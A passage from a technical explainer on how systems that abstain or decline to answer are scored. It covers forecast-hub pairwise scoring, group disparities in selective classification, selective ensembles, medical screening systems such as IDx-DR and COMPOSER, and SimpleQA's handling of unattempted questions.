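Even among the teams that qualified, many missed some weeks. This makes a simple average misleading, because the weighted interval score is much higher during a surge. Suppose that model A forecasts only ten quiet weeks, while model B and the baseline also forecast ten surge weeks:

| | Average score in quiet weeks | Average score in surge weeks | Average of all submitted forecasts |
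|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | no forecasts | 10 |
| Model B | 8 | 40 | 24 |
| Baseline | 12 | 40 | 26 |

In the ten weeks that both A and B forecast, A's score is 25% worse than B's, although A looks more than twice as good on the raw averages.

Dividing each model's average by the baseline's average for the same weeks removes only some of the distortion. A's ratio is 10/12, or 0.83, and B's is 24/26, or 0.92. A still looks better because it forecast only quiet weeks, when the baseline is easier to beat. Lopez and colleagues also found, in the real data, that the baseline did relatively badly in the lulls between waves.

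Both Hubs' researchers therefore compared every model with every other one:

1. For each pair of models, take only the targets that both of them forecast, and divide one model's average score by the other's.
2. For each model, multiply its ratios against all M models, including a ratio of 1 against itself, and take the M-th root. This is the geometric mean.
3. Divide the result by the baseline's geometric mean, so that the baseline scores exactly 1.

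In the example, A's ratios are 1 against itself, 10/8 against B and 10/12 against the baseline, so its geometric mean is 1.01. The geometric mean is 0.90 for B and 1.09 for the baseline. The final scores are 0.93 for A and 0.83 for B, which puts B ahead.

These scores are good for ranking models, but they don't have a simple meaning. Over the 20 weeks, B's average was only 8% lower than the baseline's, although a score of 0.83 would normally mean 17% lower. The rest of the apparent advantage comes from the comparison with A. Adding or removing other models can therefore change a model's score even if its forecasts stay the same. When no forecasts are missing, the score is the model's average divided by the baseline's, so other models don't affect it.

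The method also can't show how A would have done in the surge. If A had averaged 25 in those ten weeks, its overall average would have been 17.5, making it the better model. If it had averaged 60, its overall average would have been 35, worse than the baseline's. Its pairwise score is 0.93 in both cases because the calculation leaves out those weeks. The specialists algorithm has the same limitation, because its guarantee covers only the rounds in which a model is awake.

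In the study by Lopez and colleagues, LNQ-ens1 had the best scores on most measures, and it was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the reported numbers at the national, state and county levels. But the team submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves. Its forecasts did cover the difficult winter of 2020. Pairwise scoring compares models only on the targets they share, but interval coverage has no such adjustment, so the coverage figures for models that continued include two waves that LNQ-ens1 missed.

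The Hub can't fill this gap with a shadow run, because it stored the teams' forecasts but not their models' code. A team could rerun its own model on the missing weeks, but it would have to use the figures available at the time. Health agencies later revised many of those figures, and a rerun on the corrected ones would include information that no forecaster had then.

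## Classifiers whose abstentions raise the average and hurt a group

The US Hub withdrew the same longer forecasts for every state, but a classifier that abstains case by case can skip one group of people much more often than another. It can also become less accurate on the cases it still answers from that group, even as its average accuracy improves.

Suppose a model classifies 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. At first it answers all of them, and then it starts skipping the cases where its confidence is low.

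| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right when it answers every case | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Cases attempted with abstention | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Right answers among those attempted | 679 | 22 | 701 |
| Coverage | 77.8% | 40% | 74% |
| Selective accuracy | 97% | 55% | 94.7% |

Average accuracy rises from 87% to a selective accuracy of 94.7%, but an answer given to a member of the minority now has only a 55% chance of being right. Anyone who knows only the average will trust that answer far too much.

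For the majority, the model's confidence is a good filter. The model got 97% of the attempted cases right and would have got only 65.5% of the skipped ones right. For the minority, the model was less accurate on the 40 cases it attempted than it would have been on the 60 it skipped, of which it would have got 38 (63%) right. If skipping those 60 was worthwhile, skipping the other 40 would have been even more worthwhile.

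### Five datasets with a misleading shortcut

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in real models. It uses five datasets in which some attribute usually accompanies the right answer but isn't what the model is supposed to detect. Waterbirds, for example, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds have water behind them, so a model can do well by recognising water. It then tends to fail on waterbirds with land behind them, which are only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

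| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person in the photo blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
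| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises, but slowly |

Each group, such as blond men, combines a correct answer with an attribute. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case.

The models abstain by the same kind of rule as Softmax Response, the simple method that Lee and colleagues compared with MetaSE. With two possible labels, the confidence is:

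confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to its chosen label. The confidence is 0 when p is 0.5, about 1.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.99. The model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is the same for all groups because the model isn't given the group each case belongs to.

As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group fell, so the model was less accurate on that group when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, every group improved, but the gap between groups widened. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. Jones and colleagues got similar results with another measure of confidence, based on how much the model's output varies when random parts of the network are turned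 off.

To judge how much of the harm comes from the selector, they compared each model with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads its abstentions evenly over the groups. In the 1,000-case example, the model keeps 701 of its 870 right answers and 39 of its 130 wrong ones. Spread evenly, that would leave the minority with about 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, a selective accuracy of 80% instead of 55%. Nobody could build the imaginary model, because it needs the correct answers in advance, but it shows how each group could have fared at the same average accuracy. On the worst groups in the five datasets, the real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones.

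### Why confident answers can be less accurate

Whether abstentions help or hurt a group depends on how the model's confidence is distributed within that group. Jones and colleagues give each case a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the classifier abstains on every case between −1 and 1, leaving only the right answers above 1 and the wrong answers below −1.

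Suppose that signed confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three groups:

| Average signed confidence | Accuracy on all cases | Selective accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, raising the threshold improves a model's accuracy on a group if the model gets at least half of that group right, and lowers it otherwise. This fits CelebA, where the model got fewer than half of the worst group right.

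The minority in the 1,000-case example started at 60% accuracy, so a symmetric curve of this kind can't explain its decline. The group must have had an unusually large share of confident mistakes. The curves for the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device are also skewed toward confident mistakes. The model got more than half of each group right, but its accuracy on them rose and then fell as coverage dropped. The theory doesn't predict when this reversal happens.

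A group can also gain accuracy and still fall further behind. As the model abstains more, it first skips the cases on which it is nearly undecided. For the worst group to do at least as well as under even-handed abstention at every threshold, these cases must be more common in that group than elsewhere, by a factor at least as large as the ratio of the error rates. If the model gets 40% of the worst group's cases wrong and 10% of everyone else's, nearly undecided cases must be at least four times as common in the worst group. Closing the accuracy gap through abstention therefore tends to mean answering fewer of that group's cases, at least at first.

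### Better training and a different confidence score

Since the harm grows with the gap between groups before any abstention, Jones and colleagues tried to close that gap in training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group with 1% of the examples has little influence. They instead used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the error of the worst-performing group. Accuracy on the worst groups then improved consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate that even-handed abstention would give, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

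The method requires someone to label the group of every training example, so it can't protect a group that nobody has thought to record. There were also a few exceptions at very low coverage. Accuracy fell for two MultiNLI groups when the model answered less than 1% of their cases, but Jones and colleagues checked the 20 most confident cases and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested whether a different confidence score could help without retraining. They used models that compare an image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird" and give each description a score. A common measure of confidence is the gap between the top two scores. The table shows the results for one model, SigLIP, on Waterbirds:

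| Coverage | Error rate on attempted cases | Highest error rate in any group | Lowest coverage of any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.0% | 14.6% | 51.2% | 74.7% |
| 77.9% | 12.2% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| 68.6% | 10.3% | 52.7% | 43.5% |

The worst group's error rate rises slightly here, but for another model, LAION CLIP, it rose from 73.0% to 78.6% while the average error rate fell from 37.2% to 34.7%.

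Using only the top score to measure confidence made SigLIP abstain much more evenly across groups. At about 69% coverage, it attempted at least 65% of every group, and the worst group's error rate was 44.9%. However, the average error rate rose from 10.3% to 15.6%.

On NICO++, a set of photos of everyday things in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points at about 80% coverage. Sahoo and colleagues also compared the change with adding random noise to the original score, which evens out coverage by making abstention more random. For one of the three models, noise did at least as well on both evenness of coverage and average error. A smaller coverage gap is therefore weak evidence of a better selector unless the selector also beats noise.

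Improving the answers themselves seems more dependable. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the two words "waterbird" and "landbird" with the names of 200 species in a test of OpenAI's CLIP model. With the model answering about 90% of cases, the change cut the worst group's error rate from 57.2% to 30.6%. The rate fell to 24.0% when the model answered only 70% of cases. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' advice to close the gap first and abstain afterwards.

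### Ensembles that answer only when their members agree

An ensemble can use disagreement among its component models as a warning, instead of relying on one model's confidence. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) wanted to prevent decisions that depend on chance in training. They trained models that differed only in their random starting values, and compared 24 at a time. On a German credit-risk dataset, at least two of the 24 disagreed on 57% of the test cases. On the other six datasets, at least two disagreed on between about 4% and 10%.

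Their selective ensemble works like this:

1. Every component model votes.
2. The system counts the votes for the two most popular answers.
3. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction.
4. If the result is 5% or less, the system gives the winning answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Five models can never pass this test. Even if all five agree, a coin would give five heads or five tails 2 × (1/2)⁵ of the time, or 6.25%. The ensemble therefore abstained on 100% of cases in every dataset. Larger ensembles need a smaller majority, as the results for German credit show:

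| Component models | Votes needed | Abstention rate | Share of all cases answered correctly | Accuracy of an ordinary ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 100% | 0% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 57.6% | 74.6% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 66.4% | 74.7% |

With 20 models, the abstention rate on the other six datasets was between 1.4% and 3.6%.

Black and colleagues count abstentions as errors, so the ensemble that answers nothing scores 0%. By contrast, *CHASE* gives such a system a perfect selective risk of 0. Counting abstentions as errors is harsh on a system that passes its skipped cases to a competent person, but it prevents a system from scoring well by answering almost nothing. In the medical imaging results that Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues report in *DEGRE*, one method rejected 96% of the COVID X-rays and classified all the rest correctly.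 It would score about 4% if the rejected images counted as errors.

With ten models, selective accuracy on German credit was about 81%, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary ensemble. The published figures imply that the ordinary ensemble would have got roughly 58% of the skipped cases right.

No two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers, though one could abstain where another answered. This is trivial for ensembles of five models, which never answered. The method guarantees only that, for any case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer that differs from the most common one among models trained this way. If nearly all of those models have learned that water means waterbird, they will agree on the wrong answer for a landbird on water, and the ensemble will give that answer instead of abstaining. A selective ensemble can therefore remove errors due to chance in training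 and leave the errors that hurt a group. The main results are for whole datasets, so they don't show which applicants the system abstained on.

### When averaging beats a single model

Averaging the component models' probabilities often gives a better confidence score than any one of them. Ding, Cao and Luo, in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (2023), proved that an averaging ensemble has a lower selective risk than a single member at the same coverage, provided that coverage is low enough and three assumptions hold:

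- On some cases, which they call definite, all members give identical probabilities. On the others, the ambiguous cases, the members' probabilities vary.
- Among a member's most confident answers, it makes more errors on ambiguous cases than on definite ones.
- Each member is sometimes almost certain on both kinds of case.

The proof works because an average probability can be close to 1 only if every member's probability is. For five members to average 0.98 on an answer, their probabilities can fall short of 1 by at most 0.10 in total, so each must be at least 0.90. A single member may be that confident about an ambiguous case by chance, but all five rarely are. Averaging therefore moves ambiguous cases down the ranking, and the ensemble skips them sooner.

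In tests on three image and three text datasets, five-member ensembles had a lower selective risk than a single model at every coverage on all but MRPC, a text dataset. There, the single model did better at around 30% and 90% coverage. MRPC's test set has only about 400 examples, so at 30% coverage one mistake changes the risk by almost a percentage point. Nearly all of the ensembles' advantage came from the half of the cases on which their members varied most.

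The theorem concerns the average over all cases, so a particular group may gain nothing. If all the members make the same confident mistake about a group, those cases count as definite and averaging doesn't change them. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found uneven gains across groups on facial and medical images, and could explain them by differences between groups in how much the members' predictions varied. An established method of adjusting a model's decisions after training reduced the unevenness considerably. These results are about accuracy without abstention, but the same differences would probably affect which cases an ensemble skips.

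### Confidence when the data change

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures a system against a perfect ranking, in which every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that gets 87% of all cases right would reach a selective accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to 87%. The model in the 1,000-case example reached 94.7% at 74% coverage, so it fell 5.3 points short.

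Calibration, which commonly adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, does little to close this gap. If the scores stay in the same order, the system skips the same cases at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, it improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five models changed the order more and closed more of the gap than any other method in that comparison.

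Choosing which cases to skip gets harder when the new data differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on photographs with increasing amounts of artificial corruption, and on cancer images from a different hospital system. The models fell further below a perfect ranking as the corruption increased, and also when the hospital system changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more extreme result for models that analyse geographic images. As the shift in the data became more severe, the benefit of skipping the least confident 10% of cases shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models it became negative. Those models were more accurate on the cases they skipped than on the ones they answered, as in the minority example.

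Specialised pretraining didn't prevent confident errors under shift, which made up about 14% of test cases for models pretrained on Earth-observation data and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The operator may have no warning of such errors beyond the model's own confidence. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that once a malware detector is in use, its confidence is the only available signal of whether its decisions are good.

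A change in the mix of groups can by itself lower both coverage and selective accuracy. If the minority in the 1,000-case example grew from 10% to 50% of cases and the model treated each group exactly as before, coverage would fall from 74% to 59% and selective accuracy from 94.7% to 82.7%. A reader can predict these drops from the figures for each group, but not from the average alone.

### The figures to publish for each group

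For each group, a report should give the number of cases, how many the model attempted, how many of those it got right, and how many of the skipped cases it would have got right if made to answer. Readers can use these four numbers to calculate the group's coverage, its selective accuracy and its accuracy without abstention. The report should give the counts at several abstention thresholds, because a group can gain at one and lose at another.

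Each group's coverage matters as much as its selective accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models are often least certain about under-represented groups, so they are likely to abstain most often on these groups. Whether that harms the groups depends on what happens after the model abstains. A prompt decision by a skilled person may be better than the model's answer, but a long wait may be worse.

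Groups also need to combine an attribute, such as having a support device, with the correct answer. In CheXpert-device, the patients most at risk have fluid around the lung but no device, since they may not have been treated yet. Figures for everyone without a device would mix them with healthy patients and could hide the errors. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for usually checking only broad groups. It proposes using evidence from the larger groups a small group belongs to, instead of abstaining just because the small group has few examples.

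Results for small groups also need error margins. Sahoo and colleagues publish a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 cases from that group, and they include a 95% interval. In the 1,000-case example, the model got 22 of its 40 minority answers right, or 55%, with an interval of about 40% to 69%. The whole interval is clearly below the 80% that abstaining evenly across groups would have given, so the selector serves the minority badly. But the interval includes the original 60%, so the fall to 55% could be chance. Showing that abstention made the answers worse would take more than 100 minority cases.

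## Medical systems that decline to give a result

The classifiers described so far abstain when their own confidence is low. In some medical systems, a separate model decides whether to abstain. It checks the patient's data and can stop the diagnostic model from reporting a result. The system's published accuracy therefore depends on how the researchers count patients who receive no result.

The best-documented case is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office. That year IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. It is still in use, and *Diabetic Retinopathy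 Detection* (2026) gives its current name as LumineticsCore.

### The image check in IDx-DR

IDx-DR has two main parts. An image check looks at focus, colour balance and exposure, and at whether the photographs show the right area. A diagnostic algorithm has separate detectors for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and a further model combines their outputs into one result. In the trial, the two parts worked together like this:

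1. A member of the office staff took four photographs, two of each eye.
2. The image check accepted them or reported a problem.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.
4. If the photographs passed, the diagnostic algorithm reported whether it had detected more than mild disease. If they never passed, the final output was "insufficient quality".

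The retries greatly increased the number of patients who received a result. Only 64.7% had usable photographs on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed the eye drops.

The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed all the procedures. Forty of these had no complete expert grading to compare with the system's result. Of the remaining 852, IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96.1%), who made up the main analysis, and no result for 33. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, was 90.7%.

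IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the system beforehand and held the results until the data were final. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the design as "intent-to-screen", which normally means counting everyone who was due to have the test, but their main analysis covers only people with both an expert grading and a result from IDx-DR.

Of the 73 people left out, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the experts couldn't grade, compared with 10% of those analysed. Clouding makes the retina hard to photograph. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but 47% of those left out were Black, compared with 28% of those analysed.

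### Counting the 33 refused patients

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding unclear results will probably bias the accuracy figures. It recommends accounting for every person in the study and reporting the number of unclear results separately for people with and without the disease. As one option, it suggests publishing two sets of figures, one counting every unclear result as positive and the other counting every one as negative. The guidance isn't binding, and it says this option may not suit every study.

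Abràmoff and colleagues don't publish these two sets, but they provide the numbers needed to calculate them. Certified photographers took separate, more detailed pictures of the trial's patients with a different camera, and experts graded those pictures without seeing the system's results. The experts' grades show that, of the 33 patients for whom the system declined to give a result, ten had the disease and 23 didn't.

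| How the refused patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| As "disease detected" | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| As "disease not detected" | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
| As a failure in every case | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

The top row differs slightly from the published 87.2% and 90.7% because those figures come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through the trial.

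Counting the refusals as failures lowers specificity by about three percentage points and sensitivity by about four, which puts sensitivity below the trial's 85% target. The result would probably still have passed the formal statistical test, which only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%.

The paper's worst-case analysis, which gives a sensitivity of 80.7% and a specificity of 89.8%, assumes that the experts would have contradicted IDx-DR on all 40 patients whose expert grading was missing. It excludes the 33 patients for whom IDx-DR declined to give a result.

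The trial also doesn't show whether the image check was too strict. To find out, researchers could run the diagnostic algorithm on the refused photographs and compare its answers with the expert gradings. If it got most of them right, the manufacturer could relax the check.

### More than a fifth of images refused in Thai clinics

Refusing 4% of patients changes the figures by only a few points, but refusals can be much more common in ordinary clinics. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand to study a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, and the company worked with the Thai health ministry.

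Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had been trained on high-resolution photographs, but the nurses often had to screen dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

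Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who couldn't take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

The high refusal rate is probably due partly to the setting. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Autonomous screening could help most in primary care, since eye clinics already have specialists.

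To see what a high refusal rate could do to the figures, suppose that a system tests 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. It refuses 20% of both groups, detects 140 of the remaining 160 people with the disease, and clears 576 of the remaining 640 without it. Its published sensitivity, leaving out the refusals, is 87.5%, and its specificity is 90%. The clinic refers everyone whom the system refuses. If the specialist finds every case of the disease among those who attend, the number of people whose disease comes to light depends on attendance:

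| Refused patients who see a specialist | People with the disease found | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 90% |
| Half | 160 | 80% |
| None | 140 | 70% |

The system and its published accuracy are the same in every row. Full attendance is unlikely because, as Abràmoff and colleagues note, fewer than half of patients with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations. Referral also creates extra work for specialists. With full attendance, they would see 224 people without the disease, 160 because of refusals and 64 because of false positives.

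### When a refusal is safer than a guess

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a system should have answered more often. In the IDx-DR trial, the system refused to give a result for 33 patients, and ten of them (30%) had the disease. That is about seven times the rate among the patients it cleared (25 of 581, or 4%). The 30% is uncertain because there were only 33 refusals, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 17%, is four times the rate among cleared patients.

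A clinic that treats a refusal as a negative result would be making a serious mistake. A guess from a poor photograph could also do harm. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly checks for people with no retinopathy or only mild disease, so a wrong negative result could leave someone untreated for a year. After a refusal, the staff at least know they still need an answer.

In Chow's terms, the right threshold depends on the penalty for skipping a case, so the same image check can be reasonable in one clinic and harmful in another. The penalty is small if a specialist looks at the photograph the same day. It approaches the penalty for a missed diagnosis if the patient has to travel to another clinic and never goes.

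A later study of automated screening in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had better arrangements for these patients. Regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, and an ungradable image was a reason for referral. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. That total includes people with no retinopathy, so it is a better measure of the programme's workload than of the amount of disease.

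A Spanish tool called NaIA-RD also combines an image-quality check with disease detection, but it fits into a screening process that general practitioners already run. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, in which the tool considerably increased the doctors' sensitivity while their specificity stayed high. The doctor can look at a poor image immediately.

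Human reviewers also miss disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same expert standard. Sending patients to a specialist when the system gives no result is safer than sending them home, but some may still leave with undetected disease, so the 90% in the example above is an upper limit.

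### COMPOSER and the patients it finds unfamiliar

A refused photograph is usually a visible problem that the operator can try to fix. In a system that monitors patients in the background, a refusal can go unnoticed. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, it reviews the records of patients in emergency departments and intensive care:

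1. A neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other details into a short list of numbers.
2. The check compares this list with two stored sets of examples from the training data, one from septic patients and one from patients without sepsis.
3. If the new case is too unlike both sets, the output is "indeterminate".
4. Otherwise, a second network estimates the risk of sepsis, and a high enough score triggers an alarm.

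The check first calculates how unusual each case is:

unusualness of case i = −Σⱼ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for case i, and the sum runs over all the other cases in the set. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same pattern and falls as they diverge, so a case unlike the others gets a higher score. The check then finds the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new case:

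p = (stored examples at least as unusual as the new case) / (all stored examples)

The risk model runs if p is above 0.05 for either set. Suppose each set contains 1,000 examples. If 30 of the septic examples and 120 of the non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p values are 0.03 and 0.12. The second is above 0.05, so COMPOSER gives a risk score.

This method, a form of conformal prediction, measures how similar a patient's data are to stored examples. It can flag a patient with many missing tests or a mistyped value, but the system can still be wrong about a patient whose data look familiar. Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples partly by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted them, prioritizing catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms.

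The check fired about half as often for hours close to the onset of sepsis as for other hours:

| | Indeterminate hours, without sepsis | Indeterminate hours, with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

Most septic patients had several chances to set off an alarm. Across the study's six patient groups, a median of only 1.1% of septic patients had every relevant hour rejected, which left the system unable to give a warning for them.

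The main accuracy figures probably leave out the indeterminate hours. They cover about 4.9 million hours, but COMPOSER assessed more than 6 million, and the difference is close to the share it rejected. If so, counting another 12% to 14% of septic hours as missed would reduce its detection rate in intensive care at the second hospital from 78.9% of septic hours to 68% or 69%. Whether a patient ever gets a warning matters more than the hourly figure, and by that measure COMPOSER caught more than 90% of septic patients in every group.

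Shashikumar and colleagues credit the check with cutting false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models. But those models also lacked other parts of COMPOSER, so the comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect. In intensive care at the second hospital, false alarms fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient-hour, a reduction of 0.253. The check rejected at most about 28% of the hours without sepsis, so it could account for the whole reduction only if nearly every rejected hour would otherwise have produced a false alarm, which seems unlikely. A fairer test would run COMPOSER on the same patients with the check switched off.

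It is also unclear what a nurse should do with an indeterminate result. Neither "indeterminate" nor a low risk score produces an alarm, and Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two isn't obvious to the user. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with too little data might get more laboratory tests.

### What happened when COMPOSER went into use

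*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 septic patients at two emergency departments in San Diego, before and after the COMPOSER model began sending alerts to nurses in December 2022. Before the launch, the whole system ran in a silent trial, in which doctors reviewed its outputs but nurses received no alerts.

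In the five months after the launch, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, after accounting for the season, the number of patients and how ill they were. The difference amounts to about 22 more survivors among 1,152 patients. Staff also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments in 53.4% of cases, compared with an expected 48.4%.

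The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model's prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, which left no comparison group from the same period. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of them. The study didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

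The study also can't show whether abstaining helped, because it evaluates the alert system as a whole. It reports the number of alerts, about 235 a month, but its main results don't include the share of patients whom COMPOSER called indeterminate. That share could have changed since the original tests, because hospitals change their equipment and treatment practices. Shashikumar and colleagues had suggested tracking it every week or month as a sign that the model needed updating.

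*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a successor to COMPOSER that passes patients with uncertain risk scores to a language model, which considers 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it. This makes the system more like a cascade. It keeps COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar data, so it can still return an indeterminate result.

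### Reporting standards since 2025

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI system's diagnostic accuracy should report. It extends a general 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for medical summaries written by language models, STARD-AI has 18 new or modified items and more than 240 people contributed to it.

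The 2015 checklist already requires researchers to explain how they handled indeterminate and missing results. That makes exclusions visible, but researchers could meet the requirement by stating that they left out all ungradable images. The FDA's option of publishing two sets of figures goes further because it shows how much the exclusions affect the results. The STARD-AI checklist also covers how the test fits into existing or new clinical work. For a system that can decline to give a result, a useful description would include who sees the affected patients and how soon.

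Researchers may not follow a guideline even when one exists. *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit how they handled missing data and chose their thresholds. Later papers can also leave out exclusions when they repeat a result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients. The trial enrolled 900 people, but these figures come from the 819 who had both an expert grading and a result from the system.

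## Question tests that let a model decline to answer

Researchers who test language models on factual questions have to decide how to count the questions a model declines, just as the IDx-DR researchers had to decide how to count the patients their system refused. Many tests score a declined question as zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that counts declined questions separately from wrong answers.

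SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of three grades:

- Correct means that the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect means that the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. Naming two footballers when only one scored is incorrect.
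- Not attempted means that the response doesn't fully give the answer but contradicts nothing, as with "I don't know".

Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that the model got right, which they call "overall correct", and its accuracy on the questions it attempted (its selective accuracy). They also combine the two into an F-score, the harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F-score = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

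Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. The cautious model answers 50 of them and gets 40 right. The bold model gives the same 50 answers and guesses on the other 50 questions, getting 15 of those right.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Not attempted | 50 | 0 |
| Share of all questions right | 40% | 55% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80% | 55% |
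| F-score | 53.3% | 55% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | 10 | −80 |

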